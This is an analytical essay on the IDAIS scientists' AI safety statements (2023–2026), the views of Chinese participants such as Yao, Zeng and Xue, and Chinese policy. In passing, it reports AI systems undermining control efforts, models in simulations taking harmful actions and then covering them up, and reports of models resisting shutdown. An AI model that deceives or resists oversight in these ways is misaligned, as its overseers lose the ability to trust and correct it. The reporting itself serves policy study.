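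At the fourth meeting, on 22–25 July 2025, the scientists wrote that some current AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Earlier IDAIS statements had described such risks as largely in the future, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference points out.

The "Shanghai Consensus" made three demands. Developers should have to test advanced models rigorously, let testers attack them to find faults, and monitor them before and after release. The international community should agree on verifiable red lines, with a body to coordinate standards and checks. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safeguards afterwards.

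Most of the red lines in the 2024 Beijing statement limit what an AI system is able to do, while the Shanghai red lines prohibit certain actions. A model that could copy itself but never did would break the Beijing rule and might comply with a Shanghai one. Limits on behaviour may be easier for outsiders to monitor, but they allow a model to have dangerous abilities as long as nobody sees it use them. This is a weakness if models can deceive their testers, as the Shanghai statement warns.

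### London, April 2026: attacks by small groups

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the signed text in both languages. The signatories warned that "non-state actors" with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, and noted that in two years the best AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at tasks such as solving problems in laboratory work.

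They asked governments to strengthen critical infrastructure against cyberattacks and build their own capacity to test advanced models. They also asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay, and to put these in a legal agreement as well as voluntary promises. They recommended giving defenders early access to new models so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. They also recommended that developers verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities and that the leading AI countries share information about threats.

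The biological measures include limiting the riskiest capabilities to vetted researchers and requiring screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the signatories also wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests and watch for misuse, but it loses that control once others have a copy. The London text does not oppose open-source models, which Fu had defended in Paris a year earlier.

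The London text mentions loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, only near the end, as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. It does not mention red lines. It does say that some AI systems can now execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, which is close to the ability that the Beijing signatories had wanted to prohibit. It does not say whether any system had crossed that line.

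The proposed institutions also became more modest. The Beijing plan relied on an international audit, and the Venice plan on an international body. In London, the signatories asked each leading country to test models domestically and exchange information with the others. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, whereas the 2023 text referred only to "leading AI nations".

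The English and Chinese versions differ in places. A footnote in the English text defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that are willing and able to misuse AI. The official Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a government could count as a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese, so the two governments could read the promised cooperation differently. The English text also describes "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" as at stake, while the Chinese gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

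### Who signed from China

The table follows the signatory lists that IDAIS published for the first four meetings. It includes signatories with posts at Chinese institutions, as well as Fu, who appears on the lists without a post. For the London meeting, Tsinghua University names two Chinese signatories.

| Statement | Number | Had signed before | Signed for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 4 | – | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng Yi |
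| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng | Fu Ying; Xue Lan; Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI); Li Hang (ByteDance); Tian Tian (RealAI); Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital and AsiaInfo) |
| Venice, 2024 | 12 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng, Fu, Xue, Wang, Yang Yaodong | Tang Jie (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua); He Tianxing (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua); Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
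| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Fu, Xue, Tian Tian, He, Lu | Zhu Yibo (StepFun); Wei Kai and Hu Naying (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology); Xu Wei (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua); Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong (Fudan University); Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory); Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |
| London, 2026 | At least 2 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Not confirmed |

The lists conflict over whether Ya-Qin Zhang signed at Venice. He attended, but the IDAIS list omits him, while *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, an older list of participants, records his signature. The older list is incomplete for Shanghai and shows neither his signature nor Tse's.

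Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are the only Chinese participants known to have signed all five statements. Fu and Xue signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng, Wang and Yang Yaodong signed in Venice but not in Shanghai, and Huang, Zhang Peng, Li and Tian Suning signed only in Beijing.

Much of this turnover may reflect who hosted each meeting. BAAI had three signatories in Beijing, if Zhang Hongjiang is counted, and none in Shanghai. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, and five of its 15 Chinese signatories, including Yao, held posts at one or the other. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, attended but is not listed as a signatory.

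Company signatures became rarer after Beijing. Zhipu AI's chief scientist signed the Venice statement, and the co-founder of StepFun, an AI start-up, signed the Shanghai statement along with RealAI's chief executive. On the Western side, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed both.

The two signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) may matter more for policy. CAICT is a state-affiliated think tank with an important role in Chinese safety testing and standards. It also promotes voluntary safety commitments, which 22 Chinese companies had signed by July 2025.

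### Reception in China and abroad

The foreign press covered the Beijing statement widely. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* called it a "stark warning" and highlighted the comparison with Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear conflict. In China, the technology outlet TMTPost reported that Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other experts had signed the Shanghai Consensus. Hinton, a Canada-based computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, had also signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

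Tsinghua gave the series the fullest coverage, and its AI institute published the Ditchley Park, Venice and London statements in Chinese and English. This made the demands easy for Chinese readers to find, but the coverage was hardly independent. The institute's founding dean is a convener of the series, and its Chinese article on Venice was reprinted from what appears to be the Safe AI Forum's own social media account. Its English notice, Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), repeats the IDAIS website almost word for word.

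Chinese officials have met the scientists but have not publicly adopted their texts. During the Shanghai meeting, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-person top leadership body. According to Concordia AI, Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety". Hinton later told a vice minister of science and technology that AI must remain under human control. Concordia thinks Hinton probably raised the risks from his public speeches, but notes that the official summaries do not show which ones came up.

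Ya-Qin Zhang made the boldest claim about the dialogues' influence. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), published after the Venice meeting, he said that the IDAIS statements had been "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in writing policy and regulations. He did not name any policy, and as a convener he had an interest in the series' success.

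Some Chinese documents fit his claim. In autumn 2024 a Chinese standards body issued the country's first AI Safety Governance Framework, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credits with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That shows a shared concern, but Chinese officials could have got it from many sources. A global action plan released at the World AI Conference in July 2025 is closer to the Venice text, because it proposes safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. But it came out ten months after Zhang spoke, and was issued in the conference's name rather than the central government's.

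The closest match to the Beijing list is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and strategic deception, all of which the list covers in some form. People from both organisations had signed IDAIS statements, so a direct influence is plausible. The framework is guidance for developers, not government regulation.

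*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, supports a broader version of Zhang's claim. It states that unofficial dialogues, such as those at Ditchley Park and in Beijing, have "informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". That sentence does not identify a negotiation or a clause that changed as a result.

### Statements that bind nobody

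A scientist's signature on an IDAIS statement does not bind any company or government, and governments did not sign the statements themselves. Zhang Peng signed a text that urged developers to invest at least a third of their research budgets in safety, but his signature did not commit Zhipu AI to do so, and the statement created no way to check. Dong Ting of CISS sees a wider problem of this kind. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, which discusses Hinton's speech at the World AI Conference, Dong (2025) argues that experts identify shared risks at one conference after another, and that their apparent consensus hides "a profound paradox in AI governance".

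FAR.AI, which ran the first meeting, described its purpose in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments and preparing for cooperation. On this view, a statement succeeds if officials later use it, even if it has no legal force. The Beijing signatories cited a precedent, arguing that scientists and governments together had helped to prevent nuclear war.

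The precedent depends on trusted methods for checking compliance, which AI still lacks. The Venice signatories noted that states have been able to make agreements despite their rivalry because they trusted these methods. The signatories were still asking for money to develop such methods for AI.

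## What the Chinese scientists argue and how they reach policymakers at home

The joint IDAIS statements don't show the differences among their signatories. In their own speeches and interviews, the leading Chinese participants disagree about whether to slow AI development and how strictly governments should regulate it.

### Andrew Yao

In his most recent remarks, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, Yao discussed working with AI rather than its potential threat to human survival. He said that applying AI to almost any field could bring surprising results, and that the key question was how people could form better teams with it, according to China Newsweek's *知名院士，发出警醒* (2026). His only warning was that universities and researchers must adapt quickly to stay at the forefront. He probably still holds his earlier views on AI risk, since the forum was about science and he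 had signed the London statement on AI-enabled attacks three months earlier.

Jin (2025) reported in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that, at the same conference a year earlier, Yao said artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and AI safety lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. The second point reflects his background in the theory of computation, where he made his name. A programmer can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, but nobody can prove that a large language model will never lie to its operators, so developers have to test it and hope they have tried the right cases. The Shanghai Consensus, which Yao signed that week, called for research on systems that are safe by design.

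In June 2025 Yao warned, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Xu Wei, vice dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua, and colleagues had already tested for such behaviour by running 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 language models in scenarios such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), many models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up, and models that reasoned better were often more deceptive. The simulations show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in real use.

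Yao gave his starkest warning in Shanghai in July 2024, when he described AI as a new species many times more powerful than people and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quotes the speech as evidence that he makes such claims in China as well as abroad. Yao made this conditional prediction to argue for action. A year later, he told Jin that people everywhere could live better if they governed AI safety well.

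### Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Hongjiang

Ya-Qin Zhang's position is clearest in the statements he has organised and signed. In London he endorsed a ranking of dangers by urgency, with cyberattacks first, then biological misuse, then loss of control. For biology, the signatories proposed tiers of oversight modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The authorities would test the riskiest systems early, so that developers would not make the important judgements alone. The signatories also made a commercial argument that should appeal to Zhang as a former company president. In the text printed by Tsinghua AIR, they argue that a serious AI accident could make the public lose trust in the industry, just as the Chernobyl disaster still holds back nuclear power although modern reactors are far safer.

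The Ditchley Park text of 2023 also divides the risks into three groups: misuse, loss of control, and the risk that AI systems which do what their makers intend could still "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". In a comment CHAI published with the text, Zhang called it "crucial" that governments and companies invest heavily in safety research and engineering. He endorsed the group's proposals on registration and the size of safety budgets.

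Zhang Hongjiang committed himself most clearly by signing the first three IDAIS statements, including the Beijing red lines. At Ditchley Park, he and the other signatories wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a red line. They also wanted a global network of institutions for safety research and governance, so that scientists could cooperate continuously instead of at occasional meetings. By signing, he accepted these ideas, but his signature doesn't show which of them he pressed for.

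### Xue Lan

Xue studies public policy and is mainly concerned with why governments act too late. At a Capitol Hill panel convened by Senator Bernie Sanders in late April 2026, he gave three reasons why international efforts have been fragmented: people cannot see the risks clearly in advance, technology changes faster than governance (the "pacing problem"), and geopolitics keeps the main AI countries from designing effective rules together. The transcript appears in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

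Xue's answer to the pacing problem is "agile" governance. He argues that regulators should act quickly, accept that a rule will have gaps, and update it later. Governments and companies should cooperate rather than try to outwit each other, and officials should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge is enough, except when the public is in clear danger. He also calls China's approach adaptive because the government has built it in layers, starting with general principles, then adding laws on data and cybersecurity, and then writing rules for particular technologies, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI. Voluntary company commitments supplement these rules. Xue acknowledged that the system still has weaknesses.

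The 2023 measures also show the risk in this flexibility, which lets a government loosen rules as quickly as it tightens them. The first draft was restrictive, but the final version gave development and safety equal weight at a time when, according to Singer and colleagues, Chinese leaders wanted AI to help revive the economy. Learning by doing also works best when mistakes can be undone. Xue's exception for clear dangers is meant to cover mistakes that can't be, but he also says that people may not see AI risks coming, so a danger might become clear only after the harm is done.

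Xue rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race, arguing that a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries ahead. He proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards, safety technologies and emergency protocols, and help poorer countries get access to AI.

### Zeng Yi

Zeng goes furthest of the five. At the same panel in Washington, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every respect) could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way to keep it that safe.

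Zeng gave his reasons in an interview that February, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He argues that if a superintelligence's goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a disaster. Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Zeng expects this method to fail with a superintelligence because people would not understand many of its thoughts. He would like such a system to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, but he does not explain how to build one that would or how to check that it had. He also assumes that a superintelligence would be conscious. His proposed solution seems to depend on that assumption, though his argument about diverging goals does not.

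Zeng's longer-term argument is about how people and machines would live together. In a lecture described in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, he compared people facing a superintelligence to ants facing people, and suggested human-centred ethics might not predict how it would treat people. He also thinks people will have to change. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he calls aligning AI with human values "relatively easy" compared with aligning people with the future, because human minds evolve so slowly.

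Zeng has taken these views to the United Nations. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term, and he later joined the UN's advisory body on AI. He also represented China on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Governments and international organisations nominated the panel's members, so the Chinese government was evidently willing to put forward someone known for such warnings.

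### Where the five differ

None of the five gives a probability of catastrophe in these speeches and statements. Yao, Zeng and both Zhangs signed the Ditchley Park text, which says that AI may threaten humanity's existence within decades. Xue did not sign it. In Washington he treated uncertainty about the risks as an obstacle to governance, but did not estimate how large they are.

Only Zeng openly calls for slower development. In his February 2026 interview he favoured a somewhat slower pace, so that researchers could first do the groundwork on safety properly. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have endorsed delaying particular models, as the London statement proposes. The statement's signatories added that such delays need not be permanent. Xue describes China's aim as a balance between innovation and safety.

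The scientists' views on what governments should require are also in some tension. Xue prefers nudges to punishment, yet he signed the Beijing statement, with its threat to shut countries out of global markets if they fail an audit. He makes an exception for clear public dangers, so the two positions are consistent if the red lines count as such dangers. Zeng wants comprehensive safety assessments and an international institution that can coordinate governance.

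Xue and Zeng both see rivalry as part of the problem. Xue lists it third, after uncertainty and the speed of change. Zeng warns against an "arms race". In the English version of his interview, he says countries with advanced AI bear a greater responsibility to prevent reckless development. In the Chinese original, published by People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, he says the responsibility falls especially on *developed* countries with advanced technology. China counts itself as a developing country, so Chinese readers could take the sentence to be about the United States. Yao and the two Zhangs have put their names to calls for the United States and China, or the leading AI nations, to cooperate, without blaming either side.

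### Other joint papers and open letters

Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is unconfirmed whether Yao, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang signed it. Zeng also signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training of their most powerful models for six months.

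Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with other researchers, published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper warns of large-scale misuse and of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang are not co-authors.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence goes further than any of these. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Zeng's February 2026 interview took the statement as its starting point, but it is not confirmed whether he or any of the other four signed it.

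### Routes into Chinese policy

Singer and colleagues explain that academics often carry policy ideas to China's leaders and that many advise officials directly. Xue, a counsellor of the State Council, has the most formal position of the five. He also chaired the science ministry expert committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, and Zeng sits on it too. The norms included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The English translation of Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026 contains the same words. Chinese officials use the phrase widely, so the match does not prove the committee's influence, but Xue's committee did put the idea into a government document early.

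The others have less formal routes to policymakers. Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works at city level and appears to test Chinese models. Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter, and some graduates of Yao's undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, have gone on to lead AI start-ups. Ideas can also reach policymakers through written reports. Xue led the drafting of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions. It described AI safety as a global public good two months before the IDAIS scientists used that phrase in their Venice statement.

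### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gives several of these people a shared platform. It calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its eight founding members are Tsinghua, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two government think tanks, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

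Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, describe how a coalition came to serve as China's AI safety institute. Chinese scientists encountered the idea of a safety institute at the British summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced theirs. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists supported creating one in China. A month later the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to compete for the role. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a national research network. Because the groups eventually formed a coalition, the government did not have to choose between them.

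The association debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Xue introduced it and Yao gave the keynote, while Fu Ying presented it at another event and in a newspaper article. Singer and colleagues name these three and Zeng as notable figures in building it, but identify no president or director. They call Tsinghua its organisational centre, and its address and telephone number are there.

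CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and had over 100 staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Fu said the government supported its creation, but it is unclear which ministry did. Its name puts safety before development in English and after it in Chinese. The English version of the document presented at its launch calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning and does not specify what would trigger it.

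The conflicting founding dates come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. In the July 2026 version, MIRI dated the founding to June 2025 and cited the Carnegie study, which came out that month, so it probably mistook the study's date for the association's. The October version gives February 2025, as do the Carnegie study and Concordia AI.

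### How representative they are

MIRI compiled its quotations to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, and left out evidence to the contrary. Most of the quotations can be traced to a source. Yao's remark on deception comes from the South China Morning Post of 24 June 2025, and Zeng's warning of extinction comes from his Security Council briefing, which the Global Times printed the next day. Xue's line about "fragmented" efforts comes from the Washington panel, but MIRI quotes him as saying bilateral "agreements", while the Tsinghua I-AIIG transcript has "initiatives". MIRI also says that Xue has expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI, but doesn't quote him saying so. The *Science* paper he co-wrote is better support for that claim.

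There is good evidence that Chinese leaders share some of the scientists' concerns. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. The next month the government added AI safety to the risks monitored under its national emergency plan. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses AI that improves itself and reports of models resisting shutdown. A commentary on the first version provides a rare direct link to the dialogues. According to Concordia AI, the commentary was written by experts at a national laboratory, appeared in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body, and quoted warnings from the IDAIS meeting in Venice.

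Other evidence suggests that safety comes second. The government's main annual report in March 2025 promoted AI without addressing its safety, and the legislature promised only more research towards an AI law. Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA represents a minority position in a policy debate still focused on growth and competitiveness, and that the government probably supports it largely to have a seat in international talks. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Brian Tse likewise describes an approach centred on using AI in the economy. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that by late 2026 officials had announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle, yet still publicly dismissed existential threats as American fearmongering. Officials can hold both positions because a party concerned with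 keeping control has reason to fear autonomous machines, whether or not it believes AI could cause human extinction.

Chinese companies were late to act on safety. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and CAICT then asked them how they were carrying out those commitments. But Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 in which only 3.6 per cent, or about 31 models, had a published safety report. In the autumn of 2026 several leading companies did more. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of the most serious risks, DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These steps bring company practice closer to what the scientists had asked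 for, though pressure from debates abroad may explain them equally well.

Researchers other than the five are also concerned. Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of Huang Tiejun of BAAI, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua. Most of their comments were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners. Zhang said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary, but he dismissed the risk that someone might use it to make weapons. Zhou argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing for dangerous abilities. Huang has called for heavy investment in managing risk, but BAAI has produced little safety research.

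These three are not an independent sample, however. Huang signed the Beijing red lines and Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products and whose chief executive has signed two IDAIS statements. Their views show that heads of major laboratories share the concern, but are little evidence of what the thousands of engineers who build China's models think. The five are best understood as a small, well-connected group. Chinese policy now reflects their concern about losing control of AI much more than their warnings of extinction or Zeng's wish to slow down.
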